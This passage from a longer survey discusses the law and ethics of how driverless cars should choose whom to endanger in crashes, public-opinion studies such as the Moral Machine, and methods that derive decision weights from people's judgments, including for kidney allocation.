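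In July 2025, China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethics guidance on driving automation that advises developers to put human life and safety first. The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules has drafted a global regulation on automated driving, which it planned to put to a vote in June 2026. The regulation would require manufacturers to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is free of unreasonable risk. It would bind only the countries that apply it.

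Italy's government approved a draft reform of its highway code on 13 October 2026, but the reform was still a proposal later that month, according to Giornale di Brescia's *Se il volante passa all’intelligenza artificiale chi decide cosa è giusto?*. The draft defines automated and fully automated vehicles and creates a "controller", a person who must intervene in emergencies and is responsible for the vehicle even while it drives itself. In the bus example, this person would have a second or less to intervene. The newspaper's columnist observes that deciding who is responsible for an accident does not settle who may choose the machine's principles.

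### Killing by a rule written in advance

A manufacturer that follows all these rules could still face criminal liability. Many legal systems do not accept that saving several people justifies killing one. In the English case of Dudley and Stephens (1884), two shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten a cabin boy to stay alive. The court rejected their defence of necessity and convicted them of murder.

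German law asks separately whether an act was unlawful and whether the person who did it is to blame. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving explains that a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully, but not necessarily culpably. A court can consider what the driver saw and how little time there was. An engineer who writes the same choice into software has months to think about it and is in no danger. The written excuse of necessity in the German criminal code covers people who protect themselves, a relative or someone close to them, not an engineer protecting strangers. So a court might judge the engineer more harshly than the driver, even though both choices kill one person to save others. The commission thought that such judgments, made after the event, do not translate readily into programming, and wanted an independent public agency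 to collect the lessons from accidents instead.

Public approval of the rule would not be a defence either. John Harris, who raised the double jeopardy objection to quality-adjusted life years, argues in *The Immoral Machine* (2020) that finding out whom people would prefer a car to kill does not give anyone permission to program it that way.

The commission tried to reassure manufacturers by comparing collision-avoidance software with airbags. A death from an airbag that inflates improperly is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it took every reasonable step to minimise the risk. This comparison seems weak for the swerve, because the airbag has malfunctioned, whereas a planner that steers into the worker has done what its designers intended. Vaccination is a closer comparison, since a known side effect is not a malfunction, but a vaccine is also meant to protect the person it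 harms, and the swerve offers the worker no benefit.

One likely effect is that manufacturers will prefer that the car brake in its lane and will avoid writing down anything about whom to hit. People expect drivers to brake hard, so hard braking is easier to defend in court, but in version 2 it also leads to more injuries.

### The bus and the worker under these rules

In Germany, a driverless car may not favour children because they are young, even though many people say they would want it to. This rules out the age ranking that Evans and colleagues use as an example, as well as counting each child double or counting the years of life each person has left. The ban is specific to driving. Some formulas for allocating organs give children priority.

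It is less clear whether the car may use age to predict injuries. A small child's body may be easier to injure than an adult's, and a planner that took this into account would give weight to physical constitution. The Munich planner avoids the difficulty by leaving out age and sex. The car may still treat version 1 and version 2 differently, because how well the bus protects the people inside is a fact about the vehicle.

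A car with European type approval is not allowed to put its passenger first either. The German commission did not think that users must sacrifice themselves for others, but it counted them among the people who help create the risk. A planner that swerved only to protect the passenger would therefore conflict with the European regulation, and also with the German code if the worker had no part in creating the risk.

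It is unclear whether the worker is uninvolved. He is not driving and has done nothing to create the danger, but he is standing in the carriageway as part of his job, and "uninvolved" may mean only people with no connection to the traffic, such as someone in a front garden. The German act uses the word in a different provision, which requires the car to refuse an order from its remote human supervisor if the manoeuvre would endanger people taking part in traffic or uninvolved people. That provision protects the worker in either case, so it does not show which group he belongs to. The children are also hard to classify, because they are travelling in a vehicle but adults put them there. If both they and the worker are uninvolved, the ban on sacrificing uninvolved people gives no basis for choosing between them.

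The priority for human life could matter more than any of this. The bus example treats every harm as a serious injury, but a car travelling at speed may well kill a worker on foot, while children in a well-built bus may suffer only broken bones. Life and health are different legal interests, so on a literal reading the car would have to protect the worker's life no matter how many children it injured. The act does not specify how likely a death must be before this priority applies. If any chance were enough, a one-in-a-million risk of death would outweigh twenty certain fractures, which parliament can hardly have intended.

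| How a court might read the rules | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The car may minimise expected injuries, and the worker has no special status | Brake | Swerve |
| The worker is uninvolved and the children are not | Brake | Brake |
| Swerving endangers a life, and braking endangers only health | Brake | Brake |

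## Surveys and experiments on what people want

German law forbids driverless cars to favour children because of their age, but in the largest study of public opinion on such choices, people spared the young about three times as often as the old. Such studies record stated preferences, which depend a good deal on the question. Someone who has to choose between killing a child and killing a pensioner will usually spare the child, but might well prefer a car that ignores age if that were also an option.

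### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of a website that went online in June 2016 and collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. A user sees a driverless car whose brakes have failed. It will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the user clicks on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 types of character, including a baby in a pushchair, a homeless person, an executive, a criminal and a dog.

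The groups can differ in species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. They can also differ in whether they are crossing legally, whether they are pedestrians or passengers, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them. A session had 13 dilemmas, which the software drew largely at random from about 26 million possibilities. Differences such as whether the younger group is crossing legally therefore balance out over millions of answers, and the researchers can isolate the effect of age. They measured this effect as the probability that users spared the young minus the probability that they spared the old, which came to 0.49. Since users always had to spare one group, they must have spared the younger one in about three-quarters of cases.

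The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users also tended to spare women, fit people, people of high status and people crossing legally. They had weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course.

These are averages, and very different patterns of opinion could produce the same one. Users would spare the young in three-quarters of cases if everyone moderately favoured them, or if half always spared them and the other half ignored age. A government that wanted to put the preference into law would need to know which was the case.

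Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their nine preferences were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists mainly of Latin America and places with French influence. People in the Eastern cluster favoured the young much less than others did. People in the Southern cluster favoured the young, women and the fit more strongly, and had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

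Some of the variation follows economic and social conditions. People in countries with more economic inequality gave more weight to social status, and people in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues think this limits how far other countries could adopt the German commission's rule that people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. But countries differ mostly in the strength of a preference. Users in nearly all countries, for instance, favoured women to some extent.

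The users were volunteers, and nearly half a million of them filled in a questionnaire. Of these, most were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the US population, the order of the preferences hardly changed. This suggests that the sample's skew in age, sex, income and education had little effect on the American ranking, but reweighting cannot correct for other ways in which people who chose to visit the website may differ from those who did not.

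For anyone designing a planner, it matters more that the website's users knew exactly who everyone was and who would die. In the bus example, the preferences for saving more lives and younger lives both favour swerving into the road worker. But no dilemma on the site resembled version 1, in which the bus protects the children well, so the results don't show whether people would want the car to hit the worker to spare each child a 0.0045 chance of injury. Researchers have nevertheless trained decision algorithms on these choices.

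### When people can ask for equal treatment

Users of the website cannot answer that cars should ignore sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this matters with 2,352 people from the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched the two populations. Half faced forced choices like those on the website, but with one attribute at a time, such as whether a car should kill men to save women or women to save men. The others could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally.

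When participants had to choose whom to save, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results, with 87.7% choosing to save women over men. When they could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. About 80% wanted equal treatment for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

Bigman and Gray point out that the Moral Machine could also have made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The answers might have revealed a racial bias, but that would not show that anyone wanted to share the road with cars that discriminate by race.

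In a published reply, Awad and colleagues objected to the wording of Bigman and Gray's question. The first two options mention killing, while the third mentions only treating lives equally. One could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a further study of 843 Americans, they described the third option as deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but support fell by 16 percentage points or more on half the questions. On law-breaking, 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law.

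The reply also presented unpublished data from the website. After their 13 dilemmas, 585,531 users had adjusted a slider for each attribute, which they could put in the middle to ask for equal treatment. The middle was the most common position for sex, fitness and status, even though the same users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. But most users still expressed a preference on age, number and law-breaking.

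Under both methods, people want cars to save more people rather than fewer and to ignore sex, fitness and status. The result for status shows that forced choices can produce a ranking that the people who made the choices reject when they see it. The methods give different results on age. The sliders started at positions estimated from each user's earlier choices, so someone who had spared the young but wanted equality had to notice that the slider favoured the young and move it back. Bigman and Gray had better samples but described equality more favourably. These studies therefore leave open whether a government that forbids weighting by age is following public opinion or defying it.

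### Approving of a car and buying it

Nearly everyone prefers to save more lives, but this preference can weaken when people think about their own car. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States, conducted in 2015. In most of the scenarios, the car could save a group of pedestrians only by killing its passenger. The table gives the main results, with ratings on a scale of 0 to 100.

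| Question | Participants | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 182 | 76% said yes |
| Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 451 | 23% said yes |
| How likely are you to buy a car that protects you and a relative at all costs? | 259 | Median 50 |
| How likely are you to buy one that would sacrifice you both to save more people? | 259 | Median 19 |
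| Should the law make cars sacrifice a passenger to save ten pedestrians? | 376 | Average about 40 |
| How likely are you to buy a car without such a law? | 393 | Median 59 |
| How likely are you to buy a car with such a law? | 393 | Median 21 |

In the remaining survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The median share for a car that would kill its passenger to save ten people was 50 both when participants judged how moral it was and when they judged how comfortable they were with other people having one, but 33 for their own car. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone would like other people to have self-sacrificing cars while riding in a protective one themselves.

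Participants also disliked the usual remedy for such a dilemma, a law that binds everybody. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law could cause more deaths than it prevented if it put people off driverless cars. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year and a rule for sacrificing passengers would prevent another 50. If the rule delayed the cars by a year, it would take 200 years to make up the loss.

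That warning depends on people doing what they said they would do, and in 2015 hardly anyone had been in a driverless car. Participants were not keen on the protective car either. Bonnefon and colleagues describe the results as early public feeling about a new issue, which might not last. The question about buying also matters less now, because most people who use a driverless car hail a taxi whose owner chose the software. Passengers might pay as little attention to its crash settings as they do to a human taxi driver's braking habits.

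Other experiments found that people's choices depend more on circumstances than these ratings suggest. Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, asked participants to program their own car to save either five pedestrians or the driver. Most chose the pedestrians, but their choices depended on how much danger each side was in. They were also more willing to protect pedestrians when other drivers did the same, which suggests that some people object mainly to being the only one to make the sacrifice.

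The order of questions also affects people's answers. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman (2019) first asked people what they would want if they did not know which person in a dilemma they would be. Those who had considered this were afterwards more likely to favour driverless cars that minimise deaths. The question is a form of the ex ante argument, and it seems to persuade some people who would otherwise have put the passenger first.

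### Risk instead of certain death

The victims were certain to die in all the dilemmas that Awad and Bonnefon's groups used. Several philosophers suspected that people would judge quite differently if the outcomes were only probable, as they are on real roads. Krügel and Uhl (2022) tested this in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk* with 1,011 Americans, each of whom judged one dilemma. Krügel reports in the dissertation that 92% would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one in the standard case. The figure was 91% when the five had a 1% chance of escaping, and it fell gradually to 49% as that chance rose to 80%.

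When the five people had an 80% chance of escape, leaving the trolley alone would kill one of them on average, and diverting it would kill one other person. Participants split almost exactly in half. As a group, they responded much as if they were comparing expected deaths, but this doesn't show that individuals were doing so. The same split would appear if half always protected the larger group and the other half always protected whoever was in the greatest danger.

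The last of the three studies comes closer than any other research to testing the case of the road worker in the bus example. An empty driverless car had to pass through a narrow stretch of road with five road workers on one side and a single worker on the other. The chance of hitting the single worker was always 1%, and the chance of hitting the five varied from 1% down to 0.2%. When the chances were equal, 90% of participants wanted the single worker to bear the risk. As the danger to the five decreased, this share fell in the same way as before. People therefore seem to judge small risks and certain deaths by similar standards, contrary to what the philosophers suspected.

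Still, none of these participants had to weigh a large risk to one person against very small risks to many. The single worker's risk was at most five times the risk to each of the five. The gap between the worker's risk and each child's is far wider in both versions of the bus example. The empty car also could not protect anyone just by braking.

### Where a car should drive in its lane

Krügel and Uhl then moved from dilemmas to ordinary traffic. Participants in Germany saw a driverless car between two other road users and set its position with a 99-step slider. The closer the car drove to either road user, the more likely it was to hit that one, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The total chance of a collision was lowest in the middle, so participants who cared only about avoiding collisions should have left the car there.

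On average, participants moved the driverless car away from the vehicle with more people in it, accepting more collisions overall to make the worst ones less likely. The shift was small, at about two steps for each extra passenger in the fuller car. With five people on one side and one on the other, the driverless car moved about nine steps from where it would have been with one on each side. The results were nearly the same when participants imagined sitting in the driverless car themselves. A follow-up study confirmed that most people understood that leaving the middle raised their own risk.

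Krügel and Uhl conclude that the social dilemma may fade when people face small risks rather than certain death. They argue that, similarly, more people would enter a burning building to save a child if they had some chance of surviving. That is plausible, but the German study asked where the car *should* drive, not which car people would buy. Most people in the 2015 surveys also thought the car should sacrifice them to save a larger group. The gap appeared only when they considered buying a car, so the two sets of answers are compatible.

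Many people also found the task hard. Of the 4,104 people who began the survey, only 1,807 answered both control questions correctly, and the researchers excluded the rest. The remaining sample represents Germans who understood a fairly simple picture of risk, but a public vote on the weights in a planner would also include people who did not.

*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended the research to almost 11,000 people in eight countries with different cultures and found strikingly similar preferences. In every country, the vast majority of participants weighed the probability of an accident against its severity instead of simply minimising the probability. The social dilemma disappeared in all eight countries. Participants in the German study had given cyclists slightly more room than car passengers, even though a collision would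 have killed either, but people in the eight countries did not favour cyclists beyond what their greater vulnerability would justify. Krügel and Uhl expect countries to agree more easily on how cars should distribute risk than on how they should crash.

The agreement is encouraging for the designers of planners such as the Munich one, which also weigh probability against severity. But it may partly reflect the choice of questions. The clusters in the Moral Machine differed most over age, sex, status and fitness, and people have no reason to consider these when deciding how much room to give a cyclist or a full car. A car maker might therefore find wide support for leaving a little more space around a bus, but still meet the same disagreements if it asked whether the bus should count for more because its passengers are children.

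### Staying in the lane and braking

The car in the Moral Machine has no brakes, so staying on course means running people over at full speed. Working brakes make staying on course more attractive. Björn Meder and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, studied this in two experiments with 1,638 people. In one, a driverless car could either make an emergency stop in its lane or swerve, and either action could lead to a collision with another road user. Some participants knew the probabilities, while others knew only that a collision was possible.

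People who knew the probabilities took them into account, while those who did not mostly chose staying in the lane and braking. Many people considered this a reasonable default even when it did not minimise the expected harm. The other experiment asked participants to judge a car after it had hit someone. Their opinion of the car depended less on the outcome if it had stayed in its lane than if it had swerved.

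This looks like a preference for a predictable car, which is sensible partly because people on the pavement can stay out of a car's way if they know it will keep to the road. The preference also fits the distinction that Foot and others draw between allowing a danger to take its course and moving it onto someone else, although on their view a driver who stays in lane is still doing harm. The preference does not depend on whether a car can physically brake and steer hard at the same time.

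In version 2 of the bus example, two well-documented preferences conflict. People want cars to save the larger number, which favours swerving, but they also want cars to stay in their lane and brake, which favours hitting the bus. Uncertainty about what the car's sensors have detected probably strengthens the preference for staying in the lane and braking, since Meder and colleagues found that people relied on this default most when they did not know the odds. More people might accept the swerve if the planner reported precise figures, such as 0.54 expected injuries on one side and 0.40 on the other, but no present-day planner can be as certain as those figures would suggest.

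### How answers change with viewpoint and time

Bonnefon and colleagues found that imagining a relative in the car lowered people's approval of sacrificing its passengers, but did not reverse it. Other researchers have found larger effects of viewpoint. Darius-Aurel Frank and colleagues ran seven studies, reported in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (2019), in which participants imagined being the passenger or the pedestrian. Participants became more inclined to save the person they imagined being. Maike Mayer's Düsseldorf thesis, *Autonome Fahrzeuge und moralische Dilemmas* (2022), examines the same influence. In experiments that Mayer published with Raoul Bell and Axel Buchner in 2021, participants who took the perspective of passengers, pedestrians or observers differed strongly over what the car should do. A wish to give socially acceptable answers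 did not explain the results, and from every perspective a majority would save several other people rather than themselves.

Self-interest seems to have limits even when people only imagine being in danger. Noora Kallioinen and colleagues (2019) showed people traffic dilemmas from different positions. From a pedestrian's position, participants preferred the car to endanger its occupants rather than themselves, but they did not want it to save them by endangering other pedestrians. This resembles Berkey's view that occupants should generally bear more of the risk.

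People also choose differently under time pressure. Participants in Frank and colleagues' studies who had to decide intuitively were more likely to sacrifice the passenger than those who could deliberate. In a virtual-reality experiment by Leon Sütfeld and colleagues (2017), people had to steer a car into one of two obstacles, which could be objects, animals or humans. A simple scale of how much each obstacle was worth predicted their choices fairly well, but the choices became less consistent under severe time pressure. Sütfeld and colleagues treat this as an argument for letting software decide, since it can apply within milliseconds a rule that people have discussed at length beforehand.

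Sütfeld and colleagues (2019) compared virtual reality with a written survey, varying the realism of the scene and the time allowed. They found that the method had little effect on whom people chose to hit, even though victims may seem closer and more real in virtual reality. In another virtual reality study, by Anja Faulhaber and colleagues (2019), participants in the driver's seat mostly spared the larger group, as people do in surveys.

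In *Ethical decision making behind the wheel* (2020), Siby Samuel and colleagues put 32 drivers in a simulator and gave them up to two seconds to choose between a side of the road with five pedestrians and a side with one or none. In surveys, people with time to think usually choose to spare the five, but the drivers often failed to do so. Eye tracking showed that they were less likely to glance at both sides of the crossing when the danger was immediate, so some may never have noticed that one side was safer.

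A driver who has not seen the second group cannot express a preference about it, so the simulator results do not show that the drivers secretly held different moral views. They are evidence that watching people drive is not always a more reliable way to learn their values than asking them. For a choice between five people and one, the survey may be the better guide to what the driver would have wanted.

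People's answers can change for reasons other than bias. In another study that Krügel reports, 1,138 Americans chose between two courses for a driverless car that might kill someone. In some versions, the car would stop afterwards, call the police and record the accident if it took one course, but would drive on if it took the other. This difference did not alter anyone's chance of survival, yet it substantially affected which course people chose. Participants may have thought that a car wrongs its victim a second time by leaving the scene, though an economist might call their response irrational because the dead gain nothing from the phone call. A cost function that scores only injuries omits this second wrong.

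### Whether people repeat their own answers

The differences described so far are mostly between groups of people who answered different questions. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Kyle Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked the same people which of two patients should receive a kidney, repeating the same questions in a different order in ten sessions over two weeks. On the controversial questions, participants departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18% of the time. They did so more often on questions they found difficult and took longer to answer.

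In a study as large as the Moral Machine, random changes of mind in opposite directions largely cancel out when researchers want to know which of two options is more popular. But they make preferences look weaker than they are. If everybody preferred the same option but 15% of answers were mistakes, the survey would record 85% support, and designers who used that figure as a weight would build those mistakes into the car.

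This changeability matters more for a car that asks its owner for instructions. Some philosophers have proposed an "ethical knob" that would let each passenger choose between protecting themselves and protecting others. If people's moral choices about driving are as changeable as those about kidneys, an owner might choose a different setting on a different day, and a person hit by the car could reasonably complain that their life had depended on the owner's mood.

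### What stated preferences can justify

Armin Grunwald, who had served on the German ethics commission, thought the Moral Machine made a beginner's mistake by inferring what is right from what people want. In Science Media Center's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?*, a collection of experts' reactions, he warned that by the same logic, polling people after every serious crime would almost certainly lead to the death penalty. Other critics, whom Krügel summarises, add that a survey collects choices without the arguments for them, and that most participants had no experience of driverless cars and might change their minds once they did.

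Awad and colleagues made a more modest claim than Grunwald suggests. They wrote that public preferences should not necessarily be the main basis for policy, but that governments need to know them because people will refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant. On this view, a government that forbids cars from favouring children should be ready to explain that rule when a car kills children. The survey then serves as a forecast of public reaction, but nobody has shown that it is a good one. People reacting to an actual crash would also see photographs, learn the victims' names and argue about whether the car should have been going so fast.

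Krügel defends a larger role for the public on the grounds that everyone who uses the roads bears the risk and so should have a say in how cars distribute it. That seems right for questions that moral argument leaves open, such as how much delay to accept for a given gain in safety, or how far to favour a lower total risk over a more equal one. The lane-position studies come closest to addressing such questions, and participants' answers are consistent enough to use as a starting point. A survey is much weaker support for a rule that harms a particular group, because the group may be too small to affect the result. Road workers, for example, make up very few of the people who take online surveys. If people favour those whose place they can imagine taking, even a representative sample will probably favour schoolchildren over a road worker, because it will contain far more parents of schoolchildren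 than people who expect to be the worker.

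## Rules drawn from the judgments of managers, doctors and voters

A company that doubts the public's answers could instead ask people who make these decisions for a living, such as safety managers, surgeons or engineers. They know more about the consequences, but they often cannot state the rule they follow. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of skill tacit knowledge. Unlike the two managers in the earlier example, a real manager may have no clear limit in mind for dollars spent per life saved, so researchers have to work one out from the manager's decisions.

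### Reasons without weights

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, observe that people seem better at naming the features that matter than at saying how much each should count. Most people can say that age and time on the waiting list should both affect who gets a kidney, but find it much harder to say how many years of waiting make up for ten years of age. A feature's weight can also depend on the case. Many people see having five children at home as a reason to give a patient a kidney, but it may count for little if the patient has a conviction for child abuse, and a rule with one fixed weight per child cannot reflect that difference.

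Driving experts have similar trouble. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, and sorted their answers into 13 kinds of reason, such as safety, legality, comfort and fairness. They then showed the experts a driverless car behind a cyclist travelling half as fast. A double yellow line forbade overtaking, the opposite lane was empty, and the passenger had an important meeting.

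Several experts thought the car should cross the line. Only the one specialist in law said outright that it should stay behind the cyclist. The interviewers had asked what the car would do, so these opinions about what it should do come only from experts who volunteered them. Safety was the main concern throughout, but it supported both choices. Staying behind avoids a risky manoeuvre but may disrupt traffic and make the cyclist nervous. To turn "safety first" into a rule that a planner can follow, engineers would still have to estimate the risk of each choice and decide how much delay or law-breaking a given cut in risk is worth.

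### What a rested surgeon would decide

Experts also decide in poor conditions. A transplant surgeon told Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg about a 3 a.m. phone call after a kidney donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose which patient would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some of his patients more than others. Software that learned from decisions like this one would copy the effects of his tiredness and any favouritism along with his expertise.

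Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose to model what a person would judge if rested, informed and impartial. Researchers first ask doctors and the public which features of patients should and should not affect who gets a kidney. They edit the list and check it with new participants. They then make up pairs of patients in which the features conflict and ask which patient should get the kidney, with a coin toss as a third option. Finally, they use machine learning to fit a model to each person's answers.

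The last step is to correct the model. If people change their answers after learning more about the patients, their first answers depended on ignorance, and researchers can adjust the model for this. They can look for confusion by describing each patient with three, six or nine features and checking whether the weight people give a feature changes as the descriptions get longer. They can leave out race and wealth, though a postcode may reveal both. The surgeon would use the finished model for a second opinion. If its answer differed from his, he would have a reason to think again or call the hospital's ethics committee.

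Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not tested all of these corrections, and some look difficult. They admit, for instance, that confusion is hard to tell from a sensible response to context. Somebody also has to decide which influences are errors. To avoid imposing their own view, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg correct only what people themselves would regard as a mistake. That works for racial bias, which nearly everybody rejects, but not for the preference for staying in the lane and braking. Some psychologists would call this preference a bias, others might defend it as a moral principle, and many people would probably keep it after careful thought.

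A driverless car also has no time for a second opinion, so its designers would have to let the model of the rested expert make the decision, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not want it to do for surgeons.

### Turning choices into weights

Most researchers in this field infer weights from choices between two options. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, give a small example with three patients. For each pair of patients, 100 people choose who should get a kidney. The researchers then look for a score for each patient such that

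probability of choosing A over B = A's score / (A's score + B's score)

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from their match results. If A's score is set at 1, the best fit gives B 0.57 and C 0.40.

| Comparison | People who chose the first patient | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 63% | 64% |
| A or C | 72% | 71% |
| B or C | 58% | 59% |

These scores measure how many people agree, not how much they think is at stake, so they don't show that C's life counts for 40% of A's. Suppose A has waited one day longer than B and is otherwise identical. Everybody might choose A, which would push B's score towards zero, even if nobody thought one day mattered much. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, make the same point about age. Even if 90% of people would save a young patient before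 an old one, society may not value the young patient nine times as much.

### Public judgments in a kidney exchange

Freedman and colleagues applied the method to kidney exchanges. Many patients have a relative who is willing to give them a kidney but is incompatible. An exchange finds groups of such pairs who can swap donors. There are thousands of possible swaps, so only a computer can find the best combination.

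The researchers first asked 100 people which features a kidney policy should take into account. Age came up most often, with 80 people for considering it and 10 against, though the question had mentioned age as an example. Health problems linked to behaviour came next (53 for, 5 against), followed by other health problems (44 for, 9 against). Another 289 people then each judged all 28 pairs of eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness.

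The young, healthy patient who drank little won 94% of the comparisons and scored 1, while the patient with all three disadvantages won 6% and scored 0.003. A young patient who drank little but had a history of cancer scored 0.24.

Freedman and colleagues also fitted a simpler model with one factor for each disadvantage. In this model, a patient with two disadvantages should have a score equal to the product of the scores for each one alone. The printed scores do not fit this rule, so several appear to be listed beside the wrong patients. If they are reordered to fit, being 70 multiplies a patient's score by 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and past cancer by 0.29. These three factors reproduce all eight of the separately fitted scores fairly closely, so the group as a whole chose much as if it were applying three fixed weights.

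The algorithm uses the scores only to break ties. It first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks, among the solutions that reach this number, the one whose patients have the highest total score. If two patients could each swap with the same third pair, the algorithm picks the patient with the higher score. But it would never choose a swap between two pairs over a swap among three, however high the two patients' scores.

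In 20 simulations of five years each, about 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores. Every type of patient had about the same chance without the scores, but using them meant the highest-scoring type found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest. Nearly all of this difference was among pairs who were hard to match because of their blood types. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, hardly changed the results.

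Since only the order mattered in this exchange, errors in the size of the weights would do little harm. The algorithm never has to decide how many low-scoring patients are worth one high-scoring patient, and Freedman and colleagues thought their data could not support such a decision. Errors in size would matter more in version 2 of the bus example, where the car has to weigh 20 small risks against one large one and its choice depends on the size of the weights. Freedman and colleagues also described the study as a demonstration, and wanted doctors, patients and donors to take part before any hospital used the method.

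### A million modelled voters

Noothigattu and colleagues went further and let models of people vote. They used 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million users of the Moral Machine website. Each possible crash becomes a list of 23 numbers, such as how many men, children or dogs die and whether the victims are passengers. The system then works in four steps:

1. Collect each voter's choices between pairs of crashes.
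2. Find 23 weights for each voter that best explain those choices. A crash's score for that voter is the sum of its 23 numbers, each multiplied by its weight.
3. Average the weights over all voters.
4. In an emergency, give each available option a score with the average weights and take the highest.

The third step saves time, because a car cannot consult a million models in a fraction of a second. Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that, if their model of the voters is right, the choice of voting rule makes little difference. The option with the highest average score wins or ties under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support.

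The result can still differ from a majority vote. Suppose two voters each favour hitting a wall over hitting a pedestrian by a score difference of 0.2, and a third favours hitting the pedestrian by 1. The average favours hitting the pedestrian by 0.2, although two of the three voters would usually choose the wall. A large difference in this model means that a voter answers consistently, not that the voter has thought harder or has more at stake.

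The averaged model picked the same option as the full set of voter models in 98.2% of tests with two options, and in 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore loses little information, but the voter models themselves could still be inaccurate. Noothigattu and colleagues could not check them against the voters' real collective choice, which was unknown. In a simulation with invented voters, the models found the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 answers per voter and 92.4% after 100. Real users had given only about 14 answers each, too few to estimate 23 weights precisely.

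Later researchers got better predictions by pooling people's answers. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) uses one model per country because models of single users were inaccurate. It warns that its results do not justify using such models in practice.

The approach seems more promising inside an organisation. Some of the same researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that must decide which of several hundred organisations receives each food donation. A few dozen staff, volunteers, donors and recipients compared options, many answering as many as 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. These people knew the work and would be affected by the results, and a bad decision about a food delivery is easier to correct than a crash.

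Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their system also inherits the Moral Machine's lack of probabilities and degrees of injury. In the bus example, it would compare 20 dead children with one dead worker, and would probably swerve in version 1 as well as version 2.

### Whether the weights match how people think

A model can predict people's choices without reproducing how they make them. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Some participants weighed one feature against another, some gave patients points, and some ignored most of the features to simplify the choice. Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise gave unequal weight to equal differences in a feature. Four changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure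 of their judgments.

The simplest models, which give each year of age a fixed weight, cannot represent thresholds. Suppose a surgeon ignores age until a patient reaches 65 and then counts it heavily. Age would not affect this surgeon's choice between patients aged 30 and 50, but it might decide the choice between patients aged 50 and 70. The model has to treat both 20-year gaps the same, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. Freedman and colleagues could not have noticed this problem because their imaginary patients had only two possible ages.

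*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) tries to fix the problem by making weaker assumptions about how people compare two options. Its models can then recover the rule a person applies to each feature. On kidney decisions, they predicted people's choices at least as well as other models did. This is encouraging because a hospital could show a surgeon the recovered rule and ask whether the surgeon wants to follow it.

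*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* found that people sometimes answer the same kidney question differently on different days, so the surgeon's answer might change too. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines how such changes affect the training of AI systems. If the changes are random errors, researchers should average them out. But if someone has thought about the question and reached a new view, averaging would pull the model towards a view that person has given up. The four people who changed their minds in Keswani and colleagues' interviews may well have reached new views, since they had just spent most of an hour explaining their reasons.

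In those interviews, 13 of 20 participants thought AI could be useful for allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with substantial human oversight.

### Training a car on human feedback

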